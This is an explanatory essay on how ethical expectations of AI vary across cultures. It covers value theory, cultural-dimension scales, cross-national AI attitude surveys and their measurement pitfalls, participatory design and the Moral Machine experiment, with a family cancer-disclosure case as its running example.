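# How ethical expectations of AI differ between cultures, and how participatory design can find the differences

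## Values, cultures and participation: the basic terms

People in different countries, professions and communities expect different things of artificial intelligence (AI). They disagree about which decisions to leave to a machine and whose interests should come first when interests conflict. Psychologists and survey researchers study these differences with questionnaires and experiments. Designers can study them through participatory design, in which they design a system together with the people who will use it or be affected by it. The two groups do not always mean the same things by "values", "culture" and "fairness".

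Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to pass on test results. A patient's biopsy shows advanced cancer, and her son has asked the ward to speak to him first. Doctors in Western health systems would usually tell her directly. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how many cancer patients in China, Pakistan and Lebanon do not know their diagnosis, because physicians tell the relatives and let them decide whether to tell the patient. Researchers already test AI assistants on such problems. *CultureConverse* (2026), a set of simulated conversations for East and Southeast Asia, includes treatment decisions in which family, clinicians and religious belief conflict.

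### Values, attitudes and norms

A value is something a person considers important in judging how the assistant should behave, such as honesty or care for the vulnerable. The psychologist Schwartz (2022) describes values as goals that hold across situations and serve as standards for judging particular acts. Each person ranks their values, and because nearly every real choice involves several, the trade-offs between them guide action. The son may value honesty as much as the doctor does and still rank protection above it. Schwartz sorts values into ten types along two dimensions of conflict. One is between concern for others and the pursuit of one's own success and power. The other is between independence and openness to change on one side and security, conformity and tradition on the other. The doctor and son probably agree on the first, since both want what is good for the patient, but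 they disagree about how much her independence counts.

An attitude is narrower than a value. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, define attitudes as likes and dislikes, which can be about anything from a mosquito to capitalism. A patient's comfort with a machine that delivers bad news is an attitude. She may lose it after one clumsy message and regain it after a software update, while still valuing honesty as much as before.

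A norm is a group's rule about what to do, maintained by people's expectations of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and believe others think they should. Those beliefs can be wrong. In one set of interviews, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of their colleagues would be.

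Something similar may be happening in Chinese hospitals. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, of whom 134 supported telling the patient directly and 137 in practice left the decision to the family, so at least 81 supported telling the patient but left the decision to the family. Expectations don't fully explain this, since Hu and colleagues also point to high treatment costs, scarce resources and a wish to avoid conflict with families. An assistant based on what these staff said was right would message the patient, while one based on what they did would call the son. Neither their beliefs nor their conduct settles what the assistant ought to do.

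### Countries and cultures

Culture here means the beliefs, norms and practices that a group shares. A country usually contains several cultures, and one culture may span several countries. Countries are still convenient units, because laws, health systems and survey samples follow borders. The easiest option for the hospital's developer would be one setting per country, with patient first in Germany and family first in China, but this would overlook differences within China. Hu and colleagues recruited only in Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, and even there siblings quarrelled over whether to tell a parent. In pooled surveys, about nine in ten Chinese patients wanted to know. People can also draw on the Confucian tradition to argue for either side, appealing to harmony to defend silence or to trustworthiness to oppose it.

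*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies of work-related values and estimated that about a fifth of the variation in answers lies between countries, with the rest among people within them. According to NC State University, the between-country share was 16.6 percent for individualism and 20.8 percent for power distance, the acceptance of unequal power. With a share of 16.6 percent, knowing a stranger's country reduces the typical error in guessing her individualism score by about 9 percent. Country averages can still be far apart. With the same share, two countries whose averages were one standard deviation of country averages above and below the international mean would differ by roughly nine-tenths of the standard deviation among people within a country. That gap is big enough to matter for a product's default settings, but a person's country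 is still a poor guide to her individual values.

Researchers who compare averages often use two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) plots societies on both.

- **Traditional against secular-rational values** captures the weight of religious doctrine. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) also puts strong parent-child ties, deference to authority, absolute moral standards and national pride at the traditional end, together with the rejection of divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide.
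- **Survival against self-expression values** captures how freely people plan their lives, independent of obligations to kin. High autonomy marks the self-expression end.

In a factor analysis, a method that looks for a few dimensions behind many answers, these two accounted for more than 70 percent of the variance between countries on ten indicators. This figure concerns only national averages, so it is consistent with Taras and colleagues. China is on the secular side of the map, but a designer who took that to mean weak family duty would badly misjudge the cancer case. The World Values Survey describes the shift of richer, better educated populations towards secular and self-expressive values as an "emancipatory moral progression", which adds a moral judgement to the measurement.

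Geert Hofstede's older scheme is even more widely used. It now has six dimensions: individualism, power distance, masculinity (a preference for achievement and material reward), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Hofstede based the original version on answers from employees of a single company, IBM, most of them well-paid, educated men. Critics object to that sample, and to treating each nation as one unchanging culture. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) tested three scales from Hofstede's latest questionnaire on 22,863 people in 57 countries, checking whether answers to the questions on each scale rose and fell together from country to country. The usual statistic for this, Cronbach's alpha, should exceed 0.70, but it was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance. The resulting country scores correlated only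 weakly, between 0.17 and 0.28, with the commonly used ones. However, four-fifths of the sample were students, and the results apply more to the current questionnaire than to Hofstede's 1980 data, where the scales had good internal consistency.

Writers on AI ethics still use these dimensions. *What Is Ethical AI?* (2024) derives fifteen design principles from 187 publications and uses cultural dimensions to rank them for different regions. *Whose Values Are AI Models Aligning With?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes Eastern cultures as accepting unequal power and Western cultures as rejecting it, but on uncertainty avoidance it groups Japan with Germany and China with the Nordic countries. A ranking based on dimension scores is a guess about what people want, so someone still has to ask them.

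### Eleven principles, and one word that hides a disagreement

Organisations have written down what they think ethical AI requires. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments, professional bodies and others, and sorted their contents under eleven principles.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explanation, disclosure |
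| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, inclusion, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trustworthy systems and developers |
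| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, and only the top five appear in more than half. The United States and the United Kingdom account for 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country issued one on its own. So the agreement is largely among institutions in rich countries, and the low count for solidarity may reflect who wrote the documents as much as what people care about. A principle in a guideline also differs from a value, because it records an organisation's public commitment rather than what any person cares about. The literature often blurs the two. For example, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) state in a footnote in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* that they use "principles", "values" and "attributes" interchangeably.

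People can share the word "fairness" and still mean different things by it. Jobin and colleagues found that in some documents it means the removal of bias, and in others it means respect for diversity, a right to challenge decisions, or fair access to the benefits of AI. Companies wrote less about discrimination than about fairness in general, and public bodies emphasized jobs.

These readings can conflict. Imagine a tool that allocates 300 scans between two communities of 1,000 people each, where 200 people are ill in one and 100 in the other. If fairness means equal shares, each community gets 150 scans, and at least 50 sick people in the first go without. If it means that every sick person has the same chance of a scan, a perfectly accurate tool sends 200 scans to the first community and 100 to the second. Either allocation is consistent with a commitment to fairness. *Data Governance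 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the official texts it reviews, including the OECD's AI principles, endorse fairness without choosing a criterion. Leaving the choice to each developer also carries risks. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that uncoordinated use of fairness techniques can leave some protected groups worse off.

Governments also differ in how they regulate AI. According to *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026), the European Union has binding rules on data governance and bias in medical AI, the United States has voluntary guidelines, and China explicitly bans discrimination in design, data and models. South Korea's national guidelines closely follow the EU's, and the ministry that wrote them deliberately drew on the European text. But *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) finds that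 the Korean text divides what the EU text covers under fairness into several principles, including respect for diversity, solidarity and the public good. A word count would miss this difference, and would also miss cases where two texts use the same word for different duties.

### What participation adds

Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, when trade unions feared that managers would use the computers arriving in factories to make jobs less skilled and monitor workers. In Norway, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, whose members studied the planning systems their employers were introducing and drew up their own demands. The work led to agreements that gave employees a say over new technology. Swedish and Danish projects followed, and in the early 1980s Nordic graphic workers and researchers together designed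 newspaper layout tools, testing ideas on cheap mock-ups before anyone wrote software. These workers could bargain through their unions, but most people affected by AI assistants have no such backing.

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed in the United States from the 1990s, widened the range of people designers consider. It includes indirect stakeholders, people whom a system affects though they never use it. If the hospital's assistant messages only the patient, her son is an indirect stakeholder. Practitioners ask which values are at stake and for whom, study how those people think and behave, and examine which technical features help or hinder each value. They repeat these steps as the design changes. Later critics objected that starting from a ready-made list of values, as some practitioners do, steers what they find.

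Questionnaires have the same weakness. If the hospital had asked relatives to choose between "patient first" and "family first", it would have learned little of what 41 of them told Hu and colleagues in interviews of one to three hours. Many families cared less about who heard first than about when and in what words. Some waited until surgery had gone well and then told the patient the truth in steps. Some spoke of "a lump" and agreed with the doctors that everyone would tell the same story. One man whose father was near the end of his life wondered whether stopping treatment would be unfilial, a worry he could not have expressed by answering questions about privacy or transparency. Another father had already searched his symptoms online and suspected cancer. His may be the hardest version of the case for an AI assistant, because the patient would be asking it directly.

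The reasons behind an answer also matter to a designer. One relative kept silent for fear that despair would make the patient refuse treatment. Another family kept silent because the eldest uncle forbade disclosure and the brother paying most of the bills agreed. Both would tick "family first" on a questionnaire. Better psychological support at the moment of disclosure might change the first answer, but probably not the second. The relatives described their experience in interviews but designed nothing, and the patients did not take part, so this was not participatory design. Hu and colleagues recommend that professionals, patients and families write guidance for clinicians together.

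Open questions can also show that the same word brings different examples to mind. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) noted that country explains only 2 to 12 percent of the variation in how important people rate their values. They suspected that nations differ more in the examples people think of. So they asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a value such as equality mattered, including who was there and what they did. Some described equal pay for women and men, others an end to racism, and only Indians mentioned caste. Answers also varied a great deal within each country, and it was rare for more than half of the people there to give the same example. In a second study of 677 people, participants could match examples to the right value even when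 the examples came from another country. This suggests that people understood the abstract words in much the same way but thought of different examples.

The written format also had limits. British and Indian participants often answered with a single word, and the researchers struggled to interpret some of the Indian answers, which had been written in English. In a workshop, someone could have asked participants what they meant.

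## How much attitudes to AI differ between countries and within them

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is a network of research institutes that put the same questions to adults in many countries. Its 2024 round was the first about digital life. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed how about 42,000 adults in 29 countries answered three of its questions:

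- How worried are you that in the next ten years machines, computer programmes and AI will take over many of the jobs people do? (five answers, from "very worried" to "not at all worried")
- How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car? (0 to 10)
- How comfortable would you be if a robot performed a medical operation on you? (0 to 10)

Across the countries, an average of about 60 percent of adults were very or somewhat worried about jobs, from roughly 43 percent in Finland to 82 percent in the Philippines. Driverless cars made 57 percent uncomfortable (an answer of 3 or lower), and robot surgeons made about half uncomfortable. Countries ranked differently from one question to the next. Americans were more worried than average about jobs (68 percent) and driverless cars but close to average on surgery, while Japanese and South Koreans were unusually relaxed about both driverless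 cars and robot surgeons. With about 1,450 people surveyed per country, each percentage has a margin of error of at least 2.5 points either way, so the order of countries in the middle of the list means little.

Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in answers, which seems hard to reconcile with a 39-point gap between Finland and the Philippines.

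### What a share of 6 percent means

A yes/no answer has no spread of its own, so statisticians imagine a continuous degree of worry behind it. People say "worried" once their worry passes some threshold. The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of yes to no. If 60 percent are worried, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the log-odds are 0.41. Within each country, the model assumes that individual worry follows a logistic curve, a bell shape with slightly heavy tails and a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The countries' own levels vary around the international mean with a variance of t². The between-country share is then:

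between-country share = t² / (t² + 3.29)

A share of 6 percent gives t² = 0.06 × 3.29 / 0.94 = 0.21, so t is about 0.46. If the countries' levels also follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them lie within 1.96 × 0.46 = 0.90 of the mean. With a mean of 0.41, that range is −0.49 to 1.30 in log-odds, or 38 to 79 percent worried. One or two of the 29 countries should fall outside this range, and the Philippines does.

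Countries can therefore differ widely even when country accounts for a small share of the variation in people's answers. Four in five people in the Philippines are worried, while people in Finland are almost evenly split, which is a good reason for their labour ministers to adopt different policies. But nationality is a poor guide to any one person's answer. If country accounts for 6 percent of the variation, two strangers from the same country would give the same answer about 54 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for two from different countries.

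The 6 percent depends on which countries took part. Nineteen of the 29 are European, South Africa is the only African one, and China and all of Latin America are missing. A more varied set of countries would probably produce a higher share. Random error also lowers the share, because people who answer carelessly, or would answer differently a week later, add to the variation within countries. If a third of that variation were noise, the share for people's settled attitudes would be nearer 9 percent. The other 93 percent therefore doesn't consist entirely of deep disagreement among compatriots.

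Timing, by contrast, may make countries look more different than they are. The national teams collected their data between late 2022 and early 2026, and opinion changed during those years. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out at the end of November, and 52 percent in August 2023. A country surveyed early might look calmer than its neighbour only because its people had heard less about AI.

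### Surveys that seem to disagree

Pew also surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Respondents were generally pessimistic about AI's effects on both jobs and economic inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries, more people expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years than to more jobs. The median across countries was 46 percent for fewer jobs, 9 percent for more jobs and 25 percent for "not sure". The shares expecting fewer jobs were highest in South Korea and Australia, at 76 percent, followed by the United States at 71 percent.

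In the Philippines, the most worried country in the ISSP, more people told Pew they were not sure what would happen to jobs than said jobs would disappear. Pew asked for a forecast and offered "not sure" as an answer, while the ISSP asked how worried people were, and people can worry a lot about something they aren't sure will happen. Most South Koreans expect AI to cut jobs, but they are comparatively happy to let a robot operate on them.

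Surveys also conflict over whether people in rich or poor countries worry more about AI taking jobs. In Pew's data, people in richer countries are more likely to expect job losses. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* describes a survey that found the reverse, with net concern about job losses at +7 in low-income economies and −20 in high-income ones. The Philippines again had the highest net concern, at +61, while Sweden, Norway and Denmark were all at −42 or lower. One explanation is that people in rich countries expect more disruption but have more to fall back on. The second survey also found that financially insecure people were more likely to see AI as a threat to jobs, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

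Some of the gap Pew found may also arise because more people are unsure in some countries than in others. Suppose that in two countries 80 percent of people with an opinion expect fewer jobs, but 10 percent of respondents are unsure in one and 45 percent in the other. The share of all respondents who expect fewer jobs would be 72 percent in the first country and 44 percent in the second. Pew found a similar pattern within many middle-income countries, where richer and better educated people were more likely to predict job losses, largely because poorer and less educated people more often said they were not sure.

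Gallup also polled 37 countries, and its results look much more positive. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across these countries. In 34 of them, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Western countries were again among the more worried. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

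Pew's question about mood encourages more negative answers, because it draws attention to change by asking how "the increased use" of AI in daily life makes people feel, and has them weigh excitement against concern. Across the 37 countries, a median of 37 percent were more concerned than excited, and 41 percent felt both equally. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found almost as many people excited about AI as nervous about it, and people were often both. Someone with mixed feelings can answer truthfully and be counted as an optimist in one survey and a worrier in another. Like Gallup, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more positive, and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

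### Attitudes, forecasts and values

Hardly any of these questions ask about values.

| Survey | Question | What an answer expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Bautista and colleagues (ISSP) | Worry about jobs, comfort with driverless cars and robot surgery | Attitude |
| Lippert (Pew) | More or fewer jobs in 20 years | Forecast |
| Lippert (Pew) | More excited or more concerned | Attitude |
| Lippert (Pew) | Trust in China, the US or the EU to regulate AI | Attitude towards governments |
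| Diego-Rosell (Gallup) | Positive or negative feelings about AI | Attitude |
| Ipsos | Whether AI's benefits outweigh its environmental cost | A mixture of forecast and value |

The Ipsos question comes closest to measuring how people weigh AI's benefits against its environmental damage. On average, 49 percent thought the benefits outweighed the damage and 39 percent disagreed. Disagreement was more common in Western Europe and English-speaking countries. But a person might disagree because she cares a lot about the environment, or because she expects the benefits to be small. To separate these reasons, a survey would have to specify the size of the benefit and the damage and let people choose between options, as choice experiments do.

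Attitudes and forecasts can help a government plan retraining or a company decide where to launch a product. They are not much help to a hospital whose AI assistant has to decide whether to give a cancer patient's results first to her or to her son, because their feelings about AI don't settle who should hear first. Attitudes can also change quickly. American concern about AI rose by 14 points in under eight months, but what Americans consider important probably didn't change in that time.

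### How a questionnaire can create a difference

People in two countries can also give different survey answers when they feel the same. Translation is the most obvious cause. English uses "comfortable" for both a chair and a state of mind, but German has separate words, so a translator who chose *bequem* for the question about driverless cars would be asking about physical comfort. Even a correct translation can be stronger or weaker than the original. If the nearest word for "worried" in some language suggests distress, fewer of its speakers will say they are worried.

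People also have habits in answering questionnaires, which researchers call response styles. Some tend to agree with any statement, some choose the ends of a scale, and others stay near the middle. These habits vary between countries, and Japan may be an example. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of an annual report on AI, shows rates of agreement with eight statements about AI in more than 30 countries. Japan's rates are consistently among the lowest, although the statements cover both nervousness and excitement. People who agree with neither might be indifferent to AI, or reluctant to agree with a stranger's statement about anything.

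The same reluctance could affect the ISSP results. Bautista and colleagues count answers from 0 to 3 as uncomfortable and 4 to 6 as in the middle. If half the people in each of two countries are uncomfortable with robot surgery, but a fifth of that half in one country answer 4 to avoid sounding extreme, only 40 percent of that country will be counted as uncomfortable. This could explain part of Japan's apparent ease with driverless cars and robot surgeons, although a real difference could produce the same figures.

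Psychologists describe all these problems with one simple model. Suppose a survey measures how much people value privacy by asking how far they agree, from 1 to 7, that an AI assistant should never share a patient's results without her permission. The model for each person's answer is:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The value is how much the person really cares about privacy, here on a scale from 0 to 10. The loading is how far the answer rises when the value rises by one point. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose value is zero. It includes anything that shifts a whole group's answers up or down, such as a milder translation or a habit of agreeing. The error is random and averages out over many people.

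Suppose two countries have the same average value, 6, and the same loading, 0.5. In the first, the intercept is 1.5, so the average answer is 1.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5. In the second, where people agree more readily, the intercept is 2.3 and the average answer is 5.3. A newspaper would report that people in the second country care more about privacy, though people in both care equally. A larger sample wouldn't remove this false gap. With 1,000 people in each country and a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap is about twelve times its standard error, so it would pass any significance test.

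A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing, on the same scale, in every group compared. Invariance comes in degrees. If the loadings are equal but the intercepts are not, researchers can still compare relationships within each country, such as whether older people care more about privacy, but not the national averages. If the loadings differ too, even the relationships are on different scales. Two people whose underlying values differ by four points would give answers two points apart where the loading is 0.5, but one point apart where it is 0.25.

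To test for invariance, researchers need several questions about the same value. If three questions about privacy have loadings of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, and people in one country really value privacy one point more, their average answers should be higher by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. If their averages are instead 0.8 higher on one question and identical on the other two, that question is probably at fault. Researchers fit the model to all countries at once, first letting the intercepts differ and then forcing them to be equal, and check how much worse the second version fits. They can then drop the faulty question, or let its intercept vary and compare averages on the rest.

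This test can miss a general tendency to agree with statements. If people in one country have that tendency, they give higher answers to all three statements, and the result looks much like a real difference in values. Questionnaire writers therefore include statements that express the opposite view, such as "Hospitals should be free to share results with relatives", because someone who agrees with everything will agree with those too.

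Researchers can't run the test on a single question, because a high average could come from either a high intercept or a high value. This limitation applies to Pew's forecast about jobs and also to the ISSP, whose three questions deal with different uses and risks of AI and so don't measure a single attitude. The gap between Finland and the Philippines is so wide that a quirk of wording is unlikely to account for all of it, but a quirk of wording could easily account for a gap of five or ten points between two countries.

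### Checking the questions

Survey teams can catch these errors in several ways, preferably before fieldwork starts. The ISSP standardizes the wording and order of its questions and leaves translation to national teams who know the language and the setting.

In back-translation, one translator puts the questionnaire into the new language, and a second, who has not seen the original, translates it back. The team then compares the two English versions. This catches omissions and plain mistakes, but it can miss a bad translation. If the first translator wrongly renders "comfortable" as the German *bequem*, the second will translate it back as "comfortable", and the two versions will match.

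Cognitive interviews would catch that problem, because someone would start talking about legroom. Before the survey, an interviewer asks perhaps ten or twenty people in each language to think aloud as they answer, or to put each question in their own words. These interviews also show which examples people have in mind. "Many of the jobs" may make one person think of her own job and another of factories abroad, much as the people Hanel and colleagues asked thought of different examples of "equality".

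Anchoring vignettes help adjust for differences in how people use a rating scale. Respondents rate themselves and an imaginary person whose situation is the same in every country. In a survey about AI and jobs, that person might be Ana, a bookkeeper whose employer has bought software that does half of her work. She sometimes lies awake over it but has not looked for another job. If most people in one country call Ana "somewhat worried" and most in another call her "neither worried nor unworried", people in the two countries use the words differently. Analysts can then record whether each respondent is less worried than Ana, as worried, or more worried, and compare those results across countries.

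The political scientist Gary King and colleagues, who introduced the method in the early 2000s, tested it on survey questions about political influence. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, although Mexico had competitive elections. When the researchers compared these self-ratings with respondents' ratings of the same imaginary people, the Mexicans ranked higher.

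The correction works only if everyone imagines roughly the same Ana. In a country without unemployment benefits, respondents may reasonably assume she is in greater danger and rate her as more worried. They may also be more worried themselves, for the same reason. Comparing their ratings of themselves with their ratings of Ana would then remove a real difference between the countries along with the false one. Vignettes also take interview time, which makes them hard to fit into a survey with dozens of other questions.

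### What 80,508 Claude users said

Pew and the ISSP try to represent whole populations, including people who have never used AI. For Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), an earlier wave in 25 countries, interviewers reached national samples by phone in some countries and face to face in others. These interviews are expensive and leave little time for people to explain their answers.

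For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic had a version of its Claude model interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. The company invited everyone with an account. The interviewer asked a fixed set of questions and followed up on the answers, and Claude then sorted the transcripts by what people hoped for, what they feared and how positive they were. The interviewer also asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", which is closer to asking about values than any question in the polls.

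Overall, Claude rated 67 percent of the interviews as positive towards AI. The regions differed in the direction that Gallup and Ipsos found.

| Region | Interviews (about) | Not rated positive | Worried about jobs or the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 35.6% | 22.5% |
| North America | 23,000 | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 34.5% | 21.9% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 30.8% | 21.5% |
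| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 | 26.3% | 18.5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 24.2% | 18.2% |

Hopes and fears also varied by region. In Central and South Asia, 13 to 14 percent most wanted help with learning, compared with 8 percent worldwide, and many mentioned a shortage of teachers or the cost of tutors. North Americans more often wanted help with managing their lives. Seventeen percent of Western Europeans worried about surveillance and privacy, but only 7 percent of East Asians did. East Asians were more likely to fear that AI would weaken their thinking (18 percent) or take meaning out of their lives (13 percent). They were also the most likely to hope for financial independence, which they often tied to family duty. One Korean user wanted money to look after parents in retirement. If a questionnaire had offered "financial independence" as a box to tick, this hope would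 have looked like individualism.

The sample is very large, but it does not represent the world's population. People had to use Claude already, see the invitation and agree to talk to the company's own product. This selection may make the regional differences in the table smaller than the real ones. Suppose 70 percent of adults in country A and 40 percent in country B like AI, and that those who like it are six times as likely as the others to take part. The interviews would then be 93 percent favourable in A and 80 percent in B, a gap of 13 points instead of 30.

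Selection can also reverse a difference if it is stronger in some places than in others. Suppose nearly everyone in A uses AI at work, so that people who like it are only twice as likely to take part as people who don't, while in B mostly enthusiasts have accounts, so that people who like it are ten times as likely. The study would find 82 percent favourable in A and 87 percent in B, and B would look like the more optimistic country. Anthropic points out that its users are probably early adopters, and that losing jobs to AI may seem abstract to people in regions where it has not yet reached most workplaces. Gallup's and Ipsos's results make it less likely that the regional pattern comes from selection alone, but they can't confirm its size.

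The interview format may also have encouraged optimism, because the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. In the interviews, 22 percent of users brought up jobs or the economy as a fear, while about 60 percent of adults in the ISSP said they were worried when asked directly, so the two figures are not comparable. Claude's ratings raise the intercept problem again, since Claude may rate a mild complaint in one language as neutral and a blunter version of the same complaint in another language as negative. Native speakers would need to rate some of the transcripts without seeing Claude's scores and then check whether the model's errors differed by language, because cognitive interviews would not help here.

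Some of the study's most useful comparisons are between kinds of work rather than countries. Among entrepreneurs, small business owners and people with side projects, 47 percent said that AI had already improved their economic position, compared with 14 percent of employees in institutions. That 33-point gap is almost three times the gap between Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa in how positive people were about AI. Nearly half of the lawyers described encountering unreliable answers themselves, but lawyers were also the group most likely to say that AI had helped them make better decisions.

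## Asking people to choose between values

People answering a survey about AI can rate every value highly. If a patient rates privacy, honesty and her family's involvement seven out of seven, the hospital still won't know whether its assistant should message her or her son. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2019 online survey in which 67 percent of Chinese respondents accepted facial recognition, compared with 50 percent in the US, 48 percent in the UK and 38 percent in Germany. These figures don't measure what respondents would give up in exchange for facial recognition.

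A choice experiment makes people give up one thing they value to get another. Researchers describe two options that differ on several features, ask which one a person prefers, and repeat this with new combinations. They use the answers to estimate how much each feature matters. The method removes one source of false differences between countries, because a tendency to agree with statements doesn't affect which of two options people choose. But if people in one country answer more carelessly, every feature will seem to matter less to them.

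### The Moral Machine

The best-known choice experiment about AI was the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers at MIT launched in June 2016. Players saw two pictures of a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

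The scenes varied nine factors. Players chose between humans and pets, more lives and fewer, young and old, women and men, fit and less fit people, and people of higher and lower social status. They also chose between pedestrians crossing legally and illegally, between pedestrians and passengers, and between staying on course and swerving. Each session had 13 scenes. One was entirely random, and the other twelve tested each of the first six factors twice while the other three factors varied at random. There were about 26 million possible scenes, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

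Because the scenes varied at random, the researchers could separate the effect of each factor. They used the average marginal component effect, which measures how much a character's chance of survival changes when one feature changes, averaged over everything else in the scene. For age it was 0.49, meaning that the probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. Sparing one group meant killing the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and must have been about 0.745 for the young and 0.255 for the old.

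This average doesn't show how many people hold the preference. The young would survive in 75 percent of scenes if half the players always saved them and the other half ignored age, saving them half the time. The result would be the same if every player leaned towards the young but let other factors decide against them a quarter of the time.

Players' strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and young people over old people. Nearly half a million players also filled in a survey about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine effects or shifted one by as much as 0.1.

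### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players. They described each country by its nine effects and used an algorithm that starts with every country on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar ones. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** Japan and Taiwan, for example, along with Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for the young was much weaker here, and so was the preference for people of high status.
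- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Players here favoured the young, women and fit people more strongly than players elsewhere, and humans over pets less strongly.

These clusters show how countries differ from the average, not three separate moral codes. Before looking for clusters, the researchers standardised each country's effect for each factor by subtracting the average across countries and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the effect for sparing women is 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14 in three countries. The standard deviation is 0.04, so the standardised scores are −1, 0 and +1. On a chart of these scores, the first country seems to prefer saving men, although its players saved women more often. In the real data, players in nearly all countries favoured women.

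Standardising also gives every factor the same influence on the clusters, so a factor on which countries barely differ counts as much as one on which they differ widely. This is reasonable for finding countries with similar profiles, but a carmaker that wants to know whether one rule would be acceptable everywhere needs the original figures, because two countries can be in different clusters and still agree on which group to save.

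The differences in degree do correlate with other differences between countries. The further a country was from the United States culturally, according to the World Values Survey, the more its players' choices differed from Americans' (correlation 0.49). Players in poorer countries with a weaker rule of law were more lenient towards jaywalkers, and players in countries with more income inequality gave more weight to social status. Players in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. This last result is harder to interpret, because the researchers drew on Hofstede's account of individualism, and Gerlach and Eriksson found that answers to the questions in his current scale were only weakly correlated with each other.

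### Whether a car should consider age

In 2017, a German government commission published ethical rules for automated driving. Its ninth rule forbids distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age, but leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Most Moral Machine players broke this rule repeatedly. Awad and colleagues didn't argue that governments should follow the players, but they warned that a government that gave children no special status would have to explain why, and would face a backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child. However, rules against discrimination exist partly to protect people from what majorities prefer.

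Others later proposed using the data to automate decisions by aggregating people's opinions. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises this proposal and notes that Edmond Awad described the project's original purpose as purely descriptive. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines the same proposal, in which each person's preferences become a list of weights and the car acts on the average. If 60 percent of people give youth a weight of +1 and 40 percent give it −1, the average is +0.2. With all else equal, the car then saves the young every time, even though 40 percent of people prefer the opposite.

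Researchers still treat the 2018 averages as a standard. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how close their nine effects are to those of all players combined. But the number of players per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so a model that matched a country with few players could score as less "human" than one that matched a country with many. The players were also self-selected visitors to the site, as the researchers acknowledged.

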